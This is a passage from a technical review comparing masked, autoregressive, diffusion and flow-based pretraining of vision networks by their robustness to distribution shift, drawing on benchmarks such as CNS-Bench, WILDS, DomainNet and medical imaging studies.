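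Goldblum and colleagues conclude that generative backbones performed comparatively poorly overall, but they advise caution about this conclusion, which covers many tasks besides robustness. MAE did extremely badly at image retrieval, where a frozen network has to find pictures similar to a given one. Its mean average precision on a collection of bird photographs was 1.3, against 22.2 for DINO. Scores like these reflect how MAE arranges its features before fine-tuning and have little to do with the near-tie on the ImageNet variants.

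*A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) uses ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C to test linear classifiers on top of frozen encoders from MAE and U-MPT, a modified form of masked pretraining. It compares only these two kinds of masked pretraining, so it doesn't rank them against supervised or joint-embedding methods. The earlier linear-probe results of Kong and colleagues are more informative when compared with the lines above. Their ViT-B encoder with 75% masking is 1.4 points above the line for renditions and 0.7 above the line for sketches, so the frozen MAE features at this size have little effective robustness either.

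### Generated images with graded severity

Real images in collections such as ImageNet-R differ from the original ImageNet photographs in many ways at once. A cartoon lion, for example, differs from a photographed one in pose and proportions as well as style. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated the test images in *CNS-Bench* to try to vary one factor at a time, in gradual steps.

They started with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, and adjusted it to produce images resembling ImageNet's. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, they trained a small set of extra weights that acts like a slider. At zero, the model produces an ordinary picture of, say, a school bus. As the setting increases, the same bus appears in heavier snow or in a stronger cartoon style. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as painting, graffiti and tattoo, and six are weather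 or air conditions, such as fog and sandstorm. The slider stays off for the first quarter of the generation steps, which fix the layout, so the object mostly keeps its shape.

Strong settings sometimes destroy the object, so Dünkel and colleagues filtered the images automatically. They kept 192,168 images, divided equally among six severity levels, including zero. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining images no longer showed the intended class.

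Their main score measures how much the error increases under shift, relative to the increase for AlexNet. If $E_s$ is a network's error rate at severity $s$, and $E_0$ its error rate on the unshifted images, the relative corruption error for one shift is

$$\mathrm{rCE} = \frac{\sum_s \left(E_s - E_0\right)}{\sum_s \left(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_0^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)},$$

which they then average over the 14 shifts. They also report the ordinary corruption error, which does not subtract $E_0$. AlexNet scores 1 on both, and lower is better. In the table, DeiT3 is a modern supervised recipe for vision transformers, and all the networks except the one marked ImageNet-21K learned from ordinary ImageNet alone.

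| Network | Training | Relative error | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels, older recipe | 0.926 | 0.569 |
| ViT-B | labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.722 | 0.460 |
| ViT-B | MAE | 0.732 | 0.386 |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 0.669 | 0.379 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 0.636 or 0.676 | 0.412 |
| ViT-B | labels, DeiT3 | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels | 0.686 | 0.359 |
| ViT-L | MAE | 0.571 | 0.328 |
| ViT-L | labels, DeiT3 | 0.574 | 0.382 |
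| ViT-H | MAE | 0.542 | 0.303 |
| ViT-H | labels, DeiT3 | 0.583 | 0.353 |

Dünkel and colleagues give two different relative errors for DINO, one in the main text and one in the supplement. MAE loses more accuracy under these shifts than both joint-embedding methods, whichever value is used. MAE's ordinary error is close to MoCo v3's and lower than DINO's.

They conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. For MAE, this is true of the ordinary error but not of the relative error, on which supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K does slightly better. The supervised ViT-B trained on ordinary ImageNet is again a weak baseline, since the same architecture trained on the same images with the DeiT3 recipe has a relative error of 0.610, better than MAE and both joint-embedding methods.

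Like shift sensitivity, the relative error can favour a network that is less accurate at every severity. A ResNet-50 from CLIP, a contrastive method that matches images with captions, has a relative error of 0.587, much better than the MAE ViT-B's 0.732. Yet the MAE model is more accurate at every severity. Its accuracy falls from 92% without a shift to 78% at the strongest setting, while the CLIP model's falls from 81% to 67%. The MAE ViT-B also has a slightly lower ordinary error than DeiT3, but a higher one than ConvNeXt-B.

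MAE also compares better with DeiT3 here as the networks get larger. At ViT-L, MAE has the same relative error as DeiT3 and a clearly lower ordinary error, so most of its lead is already present on unshifted images, where its accuracy is 93% and DeiT3's is 91%. At ViT-H, MAE is ahead on both measures, and its lead in accuracy grows from about 1 point on unshifted images to about 3 at the strongest setting.

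ConvNeXt V2, which combines masked pretraining with a revised ConvNeXt architecture, allows a similar comparison among convolutional networks. At the base size, its relative error is 0.680, close to the original ConvNeXt's 0.686. At the large size, it is 0.568, compared with 0.672 for the original. The advantage again appears mainly in the larger network, though the revised architecture may explain some of it.

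Because the images come from a generator, the results may partly reflect how each network handles generated pictures. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge this and add that biases in the generator's training data can change other things along with the intended factor. Their filter also relies partly on features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO, so it may keep images that joint-embedding networks find easier. Still, the generated shifts have something in common with real ones. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ordinary images, its accuracy on the real renditions of ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 2 points.

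Whether MAE beats labelled pretraining, however, depends on the kind of test images. On real renditions, Liu and colleagues found the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K 7 points ahead of MAE, and Goldblum and colleagues found it 8 points ahead. On the generated images, MAE has the lower ordinary error. Real renditions include changes of shape and perspective that the sliders mostly avoid, and the wider range of pictures in ImageNet-21K may help with those changes. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

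## Autoregressive and diffusion pretraining

Masked autoencoders hide random patches of an image, autoregressive models hide everything after a given point, and diffusion models obscure the whole image with noise. All three learn by predicting what is missing, so the input-driven argument applies to each, but there is much less evidence on how autoregressive and diffusion pretraining perform under distribution shift.

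### Predicting an image in order

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_K$, usually row by row from the top left. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole image is exactly

$$p(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}).$$

The network learns to predict each element from the ones before it by minimizing $-\log p(x)$, which is a sum with one term per prediction.

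*Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) presented iGPT, a model that treats each pixel as a token. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, too many for a transformer that relates every token to every other. Chen and colleagues therefore shrank their images, in the simplest version to 32 × 32, and replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest of 512 representative colours. A 32 × 32 image becomes a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and at each position the network assigns a probability to each of the 512 colours. The largest iGPT has 1.4 billion weights.

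AIM, from El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, predicts patches of 14 × 14 pixels, 256 to an image. The network makes a single guess $\hat{x}_k$ at the normalized pixels of the next patch. Training on the squared error amounts to assuming that the true values follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ around the guess:

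$$-\log p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k \rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

If the next pixel is equally likely to be black or white, iGPT can give each a probability of one half, while the best guess under squared error is grey. Squared error still produced better features in AIM, whose linear probing accuracy was 70.0% with normalized pixels as targets and 64.0% or 66.6% with discrete codes, depending on the kind of code.

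The earlier two-patch example is an autoregressive task, so autoregressive pretraining likewise encourages the network to keep whatever recurs across the image, even a misleading background.

The order in which the model predicts patches also matters. El-Nouby and colleagues got 69.5% when it predicted them row by row from top to bottom, and 65.8% with a fixed random order. They found that better orders spread the difficulty more evenly across patches. When later patches are easy to fill in from their neighbours, the network can predict them while retaining less information about the image.

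They also compared autoregression with masking, using the same architecture and training settings. On ImageNet, a small classifier on the frozen features reached 78.2% with autoregression and 77.8% with 75% of the patches masked. However, their masked network processed mask tokens in its encoder. Kaiming He and colleagues found that doing this lowered MAE's linear probing accuracy by 14 points, so MAE itself might have done better in the comparison.

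Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with 15% of the pixels masked. The autoregressive network led by 6 points on ImageNet under linear probing, but the masked network was ahead after fine-tuning, by 66.5% to 66.3%. As with MAE and contrastive learning, the ranking depends on how the network is adapted.

### Reading out a classifier

In a network trained on labels, the features usually become more useful for classification in later layers. In iGPT, they improve up to about the middle layer and then get worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers combine information from the surrounding pixels into a more global representation, which the later layers use to predict the next pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, probing the last layer instead of the best one lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

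AIM's best features lie about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the largest model, which has 7 billion weights, layer 20 of 32 gave 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet and the last layer gave 82.4%. El-Nouby and colleagues also put a separate prediction head on top of the network during pretraining and discarded it afterwards. Pretraining with this head gave a linear-probe accuracy of 70.0%, against 64.0% without it, probably because the head took over some of the processing needed to predict pixels.

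Chen and colleagues found that attaching the classifier to the best middle layer made full fine-tuning faster, but attaching it to the last layer eventually gave higher accuracy, since fine-tuning could repurpose the later layers.

Attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, raises a further problem at transfer. In autoregressive pretraining, a causal mask stops each token from receiving information from later ones, because otherwise the network could copy the answer. A classifier does not need the mask, and keeping it leaves the first token with information about only one corner of the image. But removing it gives every token inputs that it never received in pretraining.

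El-Nouby and colleagues addressed this with prefix attention. For each training image, they draw a random length $S$, let the first $S$ patches exchange information freely, and compute the loss only on the rest. This trains the network with both kinds of attention. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for frozen networks with 600 million parameters. The attentive probe is a linear classifier preceded by a small layer that learns how much weight to give each patch.

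| Attention in pretraining | Attention in use | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | causal | 69.5 | 77.4 |
| Causal | unrestricted | 30.9 | 52.3 |
| Prefix | causal | 68.4 | 76.9 |
| Prefix | unrestricted | 70.0 | 78.2 |

Removing the attention mask from a causally pretrained network lowers its linear-probing accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 39 points. A robustness study that did this with frozen weights would mostly measure the mismatch between attention in pretraining and in evaluation, and would show little about the pretraining objective.

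### Shifted data in the iGPT and AIM papers

Both papers report little about distribution shift. In the main iGPT experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a new classifier for each dataset and tested it on images from the same dataset, so these experiments did not test the effect of a shift. El-Nouby and colleagues did not test AIM on the ImageNet variants either.

The AIM paper includes four WILDS datasets among its 15 benchmarks but does not present them as tests of robustness. The test sets it uses have 14,961 images for iWildCam, 34,904 for Camelyon17, 9,854 for RxRx1 and 19,915 for FMoW. These are exactly the sizes of the WILDS validation sets listed in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), which are shifted in the same ways as the WILDS test sets. According to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), the iWildCam validation photographs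 come from 32 cameras absent from training, and the FMoW validation images date from 2013 to 2015, later than the training images. AIM's scores on these four datasets therefore very probably measure accuracy under distribution shift.

The table gives accuracy in percent with an attentive probe on a frozen network. DINOv2 and iBOT are joint-embedding methods related to DINO.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 | FMoW |
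|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-H | 0.6 billion | 80.9 | 58.1 | 94.2 | 5.4 | 56.9 |
| AIM | 0.6 billion | 78.5 | 57.9 | 94.3 | 7.8 | 58.3 |
| AIM, best layer | 7 billion | 84.0 | 61.4 | 94.2 | 8.4 | 63.5 |
| iBOT ViT-L | 0.3 billion | 83.5 | 61.8 | 94.5 | 5.9 | 60.3 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 86.4 | 68.2 | 96.5 | 8.0 | 66.7 |

The smaller AIM is 2.4 points behind MAE on ImageNet but level with it or slightly ahead on the four shifted sets. This could reflect robustness or the pretraining data, since AIM learned mainly from web images and this MAE only from ImageNet. El-Nouby and colleagues also give no accuracy for images from the training cameras, hospitals or years. Koh and colleagues set aside iWildCam images from locations seen in training to measure this. Without such scores, readers cannot tell how much accuracy any of these networks lost to the shift.

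### Autoregressive pretraining for Vision Mamba

Two studies tested autoregressive pretraining on the ImageNet variants, using a different architecture. Mamba reads tokens in order and carries a hidden state $h_t$ from one to the next. In simplified form,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current token, $y_t$ is the output, and the matrices depend on the current token. The output depends only on the tokens so far, so Mamba needs no causal mask, and its cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence instead of its square.

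In *Autoregressive Pretraining with Mamba in Vision*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a Mamba network to predict squares of 64 × 64 pixels, each made up of 16 patches. They call the method ARM. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the base-size network reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when it predicted single patches and 79.8% when it predicted single pixels. For fine-tuning, they had each layer read the image in four directions instead of one, and trained all the weights so the network could adjust to the new inputs.

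*Separators for Enhancing Autoregressive Pretraining in Vision Mamba* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, which extends ARM by joining four unrelated images into one long sequence. A block of 16 fixed tokens marks where each image begins. Joining the images without these markers lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.2% to 78.6%.

Both groups fine-tuned their networks on ordinary ImageNet and tested them on the variants without further training. The table gives accuracy in percent. Vim is a Mamba network trained only with supervised learning.

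| Network | Reported by | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-B | Ren and colleagues | 81.2 | 70.0 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 33.9 |
| ARM-B | Ren and colleagues | 83.2 | 72.3 | 31.9 | 48.9 | 37.2 |
| ARM-B | Hanpeng Liu and colleagues | 83.2 | 72.3 | 31.9 | 47.6 | 35.7 |
| STAR-B | Hanpeng Liu and colleagues | 83.5 | 72.5 | 35.7 | 49.1 | 36.4 |
| Vim-L | Ren and colleagues | 81.0 | 69.8 | 27.9 | 44.7 | 31.8 |
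| ARM-L | Ren and colleagues | 84.5 | 74.0 | 41.4 | 52.1 | 39.2 |
| ARM-H | Ren and colleagues | 85.0 | 75.6 | 42.3 | 53.2 | 40.5 |

In the 2026 comparison, STAR leads ARM by 0.2 points on ImageNetV2, which is well within sampling error, and by 3.8 on ImageNet-A, 1.5 on renditions and 0.7 on sketches. The ARM scores used for renditions and sketches are lower than the ones Ren and colleagues published. Against the original scores, STAR leads by only 0.2 points on renditions and trails by 0.8 on sketches.

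STAR's lead on ImageNet-A is too large to be sampling error. But STAR is also 0.3 points better on ImageNet, and by the usual baseline that alone would add at least 2.4 points on ImageNet-A. The remaining 1.4 points at most could easily come from differences between training runs.

These are also comparisons between two kinds of autoregressive pretraining. Hanpeng Liu and colleagues did not test any supervised or masked networks on the shifted sets. Ren and colleagues compared ARM with the supervised Vim, but the two models are not matched. Vim-B has 24 layers of a different design from ARM-B's 12, and it is 2 points less accurate on ImageNet.

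The lines fitted earlier to 24 supervised networks can roughly correct for that difference in accuracy. Given the two networks' ImageNet accuracies, the lines predict that ARM-B will score about 4 points higher than Vim-B on both renditions and sketches. It actually scores 2.9 and 3.3 points higher. All the ARM and STAR networks are within about 1.5 points of the lines, while Vim-B is about 2 points above them. On ImageNet-A, ARM-B scores 4.4 points higher than Vim-B, whereas the baseline predicts a gap of at least 16. Autoregressive pretraining made these networks more accurate, and their accuracy under shift rose no more than expected from that improvement.

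Larger networks changed the results for MAE, but they do not for ARM. ARM-H has about twice as many weights as the MAE ViT-L in the 55-model study and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but it scores 7 points lower on renditions and 6 points lower on sketches. The Mamba architecture may be responsible. None of these studies rules this out, because none tested a masked Mamba network on the same images.

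Matched baselines do exist for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. With the same Mamba network and equally long pretraining, Ren and colleagues got 82.5% with ARM, 81.6% with MAE, 81.4% with contrastive learning and 81.2% with labels alone. For ViT-B, however, Hanpeng Liu and colleagues list 82.5% for an autoregressive method, 82.9% for MAE and 83.0% for the contrastive method MoCo v3. An objective that works well with one architecture may therefore do relatively badly with another, and the same could be true of robustness.

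### Features from diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers mix a clean image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

and have the network predict $\varepsilon$ from the mixture. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the timestep $t$ increases, so a small $t$ means light noise and a large $t$ leaves hardly any of the image. At light noise the network can rely on fine texture, while at heavy noise it has to infer the picture from its broad layout.

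Classifying an image with a diffusion network takes only one pass through the network. The developer adds a chosen level of noise to the image, runs the network, and records the activations of one layer. The developer then trains a small classifier, the head, to predict the label from these activations. The result depends on the noise level, the layer and the kind of head, so a single score is weak evidence about diffusion features in general.

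In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) froze diffusion models pretrained without labels and trained only the classification head. Accuracy varied considerably with the type of head and the noise level. On ImageNet, a linear head reached 61.9%, and an attention head at a higher noise level reached 74.3%. On CIFAR-10, an attention head on a fixed layer reached 88% at timestep 10 and 73% at timestep 90.

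The robustness in their title is adversarial robustness, which means resistance to an attacker who knows the network and searches for a tiny change to the pixels that makes it fail. Natural shifts aren't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, but they can be far larger, such as the change from a photograph to a cartoon. Added noise may mask a tiny perturbation, which would explain some of the protection, but it doesn't make a cartoon look more like a photograph.

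Under one standard attack on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a fine-tuned ViT-B fell from 97.9% to 0.3%, while the accuracy of the diffusion features with the attention head at timestep 90 fell from 73% to 39%. The same kind of head at timestep 10 had only 2% accuracy under attack. Some other scores are hard to reconcile. The timestep-90 head has 44% accuracy under the APGD attack but 56% under AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that includes APGD and should do at least as much damage. Yagoda and colleagues report no tests on renditions, sketches, corruptions or any other shift that arises without an attacker.

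### Running a generator backwards

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Reversible Generation as Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, did test corruptions. Their method uses diffusion models and the closely related flow models. A flow model learns a velocity $v(x_t, t)$ that describes how an image changes as it moves between the data and pure noise. In the simplest version the path is a straight line,

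$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0,$$

where $x_0$ is an image and $x_1$ is noise. Generation follows the learned velocities from noise to image. Xue and colleagues follow them from image towards noise, stop partway, and give the result to a small classifier. They then fine-tune the classifier and the flow model together.

CIFAR-10-C applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the best version of the paper's method in the first row. AugMix and AutoAugment are data augmentation methods for supervised training, and PDE+ is a training method that spreads out each image's features by diffusion.

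| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed flow model | 97.7 | 92.3 | 5.4 |
| AugMix | 95.8 | 89.1 | 6.7 |
| PDE+ | 95.6 | 89.1 | 6.5 |
| AutoAugment | 95.6 | 85.4 | 10.2 |

The reversed flow model is the most accurate on both clean and corrupted images, and it was trained with only simple augmentation. The comparison is loose, though, because Xue and colleagues took the other scores from earlier papers that used different and mostly smaller networks. The flow model's advantage also depends on the measure, since corruption multiplies its error rate by 3.3 (from 2.4% to 7.7%) but AugMix's by only 2.6 (from 4.2% to 10.9%). Effective robustness can't be calculated because there is no baseline trend line for these networks.

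Its lead over AugMix is wider on noise (4.4 points) than across all corruptions (3.2 points). This is unsurprising, since a flow model learns from images mixed with noise. Xue and colleagues continue this training during fine-tuning by keeping the flow-matching loss alongside the classification loss. Part of the result may come from noise augmentation, which a supervised network could also use.

On Tiny-ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 46.9% on average, compared with a fall from 53.7% to 39.4% for PDE+. At the highest severity, both methods lost about 23.5 points. The 56.9% clean accuracy is puzzling, because elsewhere in the paper the same version of the method reaches 71.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

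Xue and colleagues show that both pretraining and fine-tuning are necessary for high accuracy. With the flow model frozen, accuracy was 54% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet, compared with about 97% and 78% after fine-tuning. Without pretraining, it was about 70% and 42%. The frozen model's ImageNet accuracy is much lower than what Yagoda and colleagues report, probably because the classifier receives a half-transformed image instead of the network's internal activations. The corruption tests include neither the frozen nor the unpretrained version, so it is unclear whether pretraining made the classifier more robust or only more accurate.

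### Classifiers that compare likelihoods

A generative model can also classify images without an added classifier. If it has learned a separate distribution $p(x \mid y)$ for each class $y$, the most probable class for an image $x$ is, by Bayes' rule, the one with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. This is close to what Schölkopf and colleagues recommend when the label causes the image. Unlike the generative pretraining discussed here, this approach includes labels in the generative model from the start and doesn't adapt the model's features to the task afterwards.

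In a table by Xue and colleagues, a generative classifier that compares likelihoods under a diffusion-type model loses more accuracy than any other method listed, falling from 95.0% on CIFAR-10 to 76.2% on CIFAR-10-C. The flow model they fine-tuned as an ordinary classifier loses less than a third as much. They note that earlier studies often found generative classifiers more robust than ordinary ones.

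## Transfer to satellite, medical, wildlife and drawn images

Developers often adapt an ImageNet-pretrained network to images that look little like ImageNet, such as tissue slides, and then use it somewhere new, such as another hospital. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets with five training methods. They trained each pairing of network and method five times on each of four datasets. On the fifth, DomainNet, they held out each of the six styles in turn for testing and trained each pairing three times per held-out style. This produced 38 classifiers per pairing, or 1,330 in all.

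Four of the seven networks are ViT-Bs, so they differ mainly in their pretraining: MAE, the contrastive method MoCo, or supervised training on either ordinary ImageNet (ImageNet-1K) or ImageNet-21K. The other three are ResNet-50s. Fine-tuning changed every weight.

The study uses DomainNet, three WILDS datasets and Waterbirds, which consists of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

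The table gives the ViT-B results for ordinary training with augmentation. The scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, average accuracy over the held-out styles for DomainNet, and macro F1 at new cameras for iWildCam. F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight.

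| Pretraining | Waterbirds | FMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 81.7 | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| MoCo | 84.7 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 47.5 |
| Labels, ImageNet-1K | 76.3 | 34.5 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21K | 88.5 | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 | 47.4 |

MAE has the best score on satellite images. On tissue slides it is practically level with ImageNet-21K pretraining, since the 0.2-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs. It comes last on camera-trap photographs, by 5.6 points, and on DomainNet, by 3.8 points.

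Results are similar with the other training methods, which include mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and CORAL, which makes the features of different groups statistically similar. Averaged over all five methods, MAE pretraining scores 4 points higher than pretraining with ImageNet-1K labels on FMoW and 2 points higher on Camelyon17, but about 12 points lower on iWildCam and 6 points lower on DomainNet.

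### Dense images and single objects

Ziquan Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of image. Satellite pictures and tissue slides are "dense", meaning that detail fills the frame and no single object dominates. They argue that patch reconstruction teaches the low-level features such images require, while recognizing an animal or a chair in a new setting takes high-level features, which pretraining with labels helps a model learn. They recommend MAE for dense images and supervised pretraining on as much data as possible for images of objects.

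Further evidence comes from comparing each network's ImageNet accuracy with its score under shift. The two are clearly related on iWildCam and DomainNet but not on FMoW or Camelyon17. However, the ImageNet accuracy of the label-free networks was measured by linear probing, on which MAE does poorly. After full fine-tuning, MAE's ViT-B reaches 83.6% on ImageNet, compared with 76% for a ResNet-50, yet it scores only 28.4 on iWildCam, compared with 32.2 for the supervised ResNet-50. The relationship would therefore be weaker if fine-tuned accuracy were used.

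The explanation is about robustness only if MAE's scores drop more than other networks' when the images shift. Readers can check this on iWildCam, because the paper's supplement includes scores for photographs from the training cameras.

| Pretraining | Training cameras | New cameras | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 44.3 | 28.4 | 15.9 |
| MoCo | 51.1 | 34.0 | 17.1 |
| Labels, ImageNet-1K | 53.6 | 38.9 | 14.7 |
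| Labels, ImageNet-21K | 55.4 | 39.0 | 16.4 |

MAE is 7 to 11 points behind on the training cameras, and its drop at new cameras is in the middle of the range. It scores 44.3 at the training cameras, and a straight line fitted to the other six networks predicts that a network with that score will get 28.4 at new ones, which is MAE's actual score. The exact match is partly luck, because all six networks did better than MAE on the training cameras and the line had to be extended to reach its score. Still, MAE shows no special weakness at new cameras, and it scores lower there because it learned to recognize the animals less well to begin with.

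For DomainNet there are no in-distribution scores, but the accuracies for each held-out style are informative.

| Held-out style | MAE | MoCo | Labels, ImageNet-1K | Labels, ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 59.6 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
| Clipart | 61.8 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| Paintings | 49.4 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Sketches | 51.7 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Infographics | 21.5 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
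| Quick drawings | 17.4 | 17.3 | 17.6 | 18.0 |

MAE trails supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1K by 9.1 points on photographs but by only 0.2 on quick drawings. If MAE's features were fragile, the gap should be largest on the styles least like its pretraining photographs, although all the networks do so badly on quick drawings that there is little room for differences. In the photograph test, fine-tuning uses only drawn, painted and graphic images, so the supervised network saw labelled photographs only during ImageNet pretraining. Having seen labelled photographs of similar objects may explain most of its advantage, but not all of it, because MoCo also beats MAE by 6.1 points without any pretraining labels.

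Short fine-tuning may be another reason for MAE's low scores. Counting repeats, fine-tuning on DomainNet used 800,000 images (5,000 steps of 160), while Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned MAE on at least 64 million for their ImageNet results. If MAE's features need more adjustment before a classifier can use them, a short schedule would lower MAE's scores more than those of the other methods. This would also help explain why MAE nearly ties with the joint-embedding method DINO on the ImageNet variants, which also test object recognition.

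### Where MAE gains more than ordinary accuracy

The supplement gives both average and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW. The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it estimates in-distribution accuracy. The FMoW average appears to cover the shifted test set, so comparing it with worst-group accuracy shows only how evenly a network performs across regions.

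| Pretraining | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 92.8 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 39.1 |
| MoCo | 90.1 | 84.7 | 55.8 | 36.2 |
| Labels, ImageNet-1K | 94.7 | 76.3 | 56.4 | 34.5 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21K | 96.2 | 88.5 | 59.2 | 37.9 |

On Waterbirds, MAE and MoCo have lower average accuracy than the network pretrained on ImageNet-1K labels but do better on the worst group, so average accuracy does not explain their lead there. MAE's lead, however, depends on the training method. It is 5.4 points in this comparison, 0.8 with mixup and 0.4 with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss. The supervised network leads by 1.4 points with CORAL and by 1.9 with GroupMix, a form of mixup that favours small groups. Averaged over the five methods, MAE leads by 0.7 points, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion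 that label-free pretraining clearly helps against spurious correlations. MoCo's average lead is 3.1 points.

The FMoW result is steadier. Averaged over the five methods, MAE pretraining beats pretraining on ImageNet-1K labels by 1.9 points in overall accuracy and 4.0 in the worst region. Compared with pretraining on ImageNet-21K labels, it is 2 points less accurate overall and slightly better in the worst region. This is the study's best evidence that MAE pretraining did something other than raise accuracy generally. However, it comes from a single satellite dataset, and it compares regions, so it does not measure how much accuracy the networks lost on images from later years.

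MAE's results on FMoW are less favourable when the networks are frozen. El-Nouby and colleagues found that a frozen MAE ViT-H scored lower than a smaller network pretrained with the joint-embedding method iBOT. When correlations were planted in the datasets, autoencoders trained from scratch did better than supervised learning on Camelyon17 but worse on FMoW. Reconstruction does not seem to suit satellite images with every architecture and adaptation method.

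On Camelyon17, the training recipe matters far more than the pretraining objective. The benchmark's default convolutional network, DenseNet-121, reached 70.8% at the new hospital with ordinary training, 82.0% with augmentation, 91.8% with mixup and 92.7% with GroupMix. The four ViT-Bs scored within 4 points of each other. MAE scored between 93.7% and 94.7% with every method, while the supervised ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K ranged from 78.9% to 87.5%.

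### Other medical images

More recent results contradict a general rule that medical images favour MAE because they are dense. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) compares DINO with MAE for pretraining on three-dimensional head scans. DINO did better on every dataset, and the developers chose it for their final model. The study compares the networks' accuracy but does not show which lost more accuracy between hospitals.

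*Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) reports that a small MAE network could reconstruct the joint space and the outlines of the bones with 60% of the image hidden. However, MAE pretraining did not consistently beat starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and pretraining on knee images transferred less well to chest X-ray tasks than ImageNet pretraining did. Good reconstruction was therefore a poor predictor of classification performance in this study, as Balestriero and LeCun found with ordinary photographs.

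*Pretext Matters* (2026) suggests a criterion besides density, the strength of the signal relative to the noise. As in Van Assel and colleagues' analysis, pixel reconstruction does best when the signal is strong, while joint embedding does better when noise dominates, provided that developers know which alterations leave the diagnosis unchanged. A tumour that changes the texture of a whole tissue patch would be a strong signal, and a small bleed in a large head scan a weak one. This difference could explain why the Camelyon17 and head-scan results disagree, although neither study tested it.

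Differences between scanners pose a separate problem for reconstruction. A scanner can affect the brightness or grain of the whole image, and masking does not filter out that variation. *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models with Domain-Invariant Multi-Modal Masked Reconstruction* (2026) makes a related criticism of masked autoencoders that learn from images and clinical reports together. Their objective rewards accurate reconstruction under random masking but does not explicitly encourage robustness to a change of scanner or hospital.

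*A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) instead adopts DINOv2, which adds masked prediction to joint embedding. The network predicts another network's representations of the hidden regions rather than their pixels. The expected benefit is robustness to differences in scanners and acquisition settings, based on earlier evidence that this approach made iBOT more robust to image corruption. The paper gives this as a reason for the design, not as a measured advantage over MAE under scanner shift.

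### Extrapolation and dataset bias

These results can also be divided by the cause of the classifier's errors. On Camelyon17, the new hospital's slides look different from all the training slides. On Waterbirds, the training set contains every combination of bird and background, and classifiers fail because some combinations are rare. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining can help a classifier extrapolate to new kinds of image but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

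They begin with a linear classifier, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right), \qquad y = \pm 1.$$

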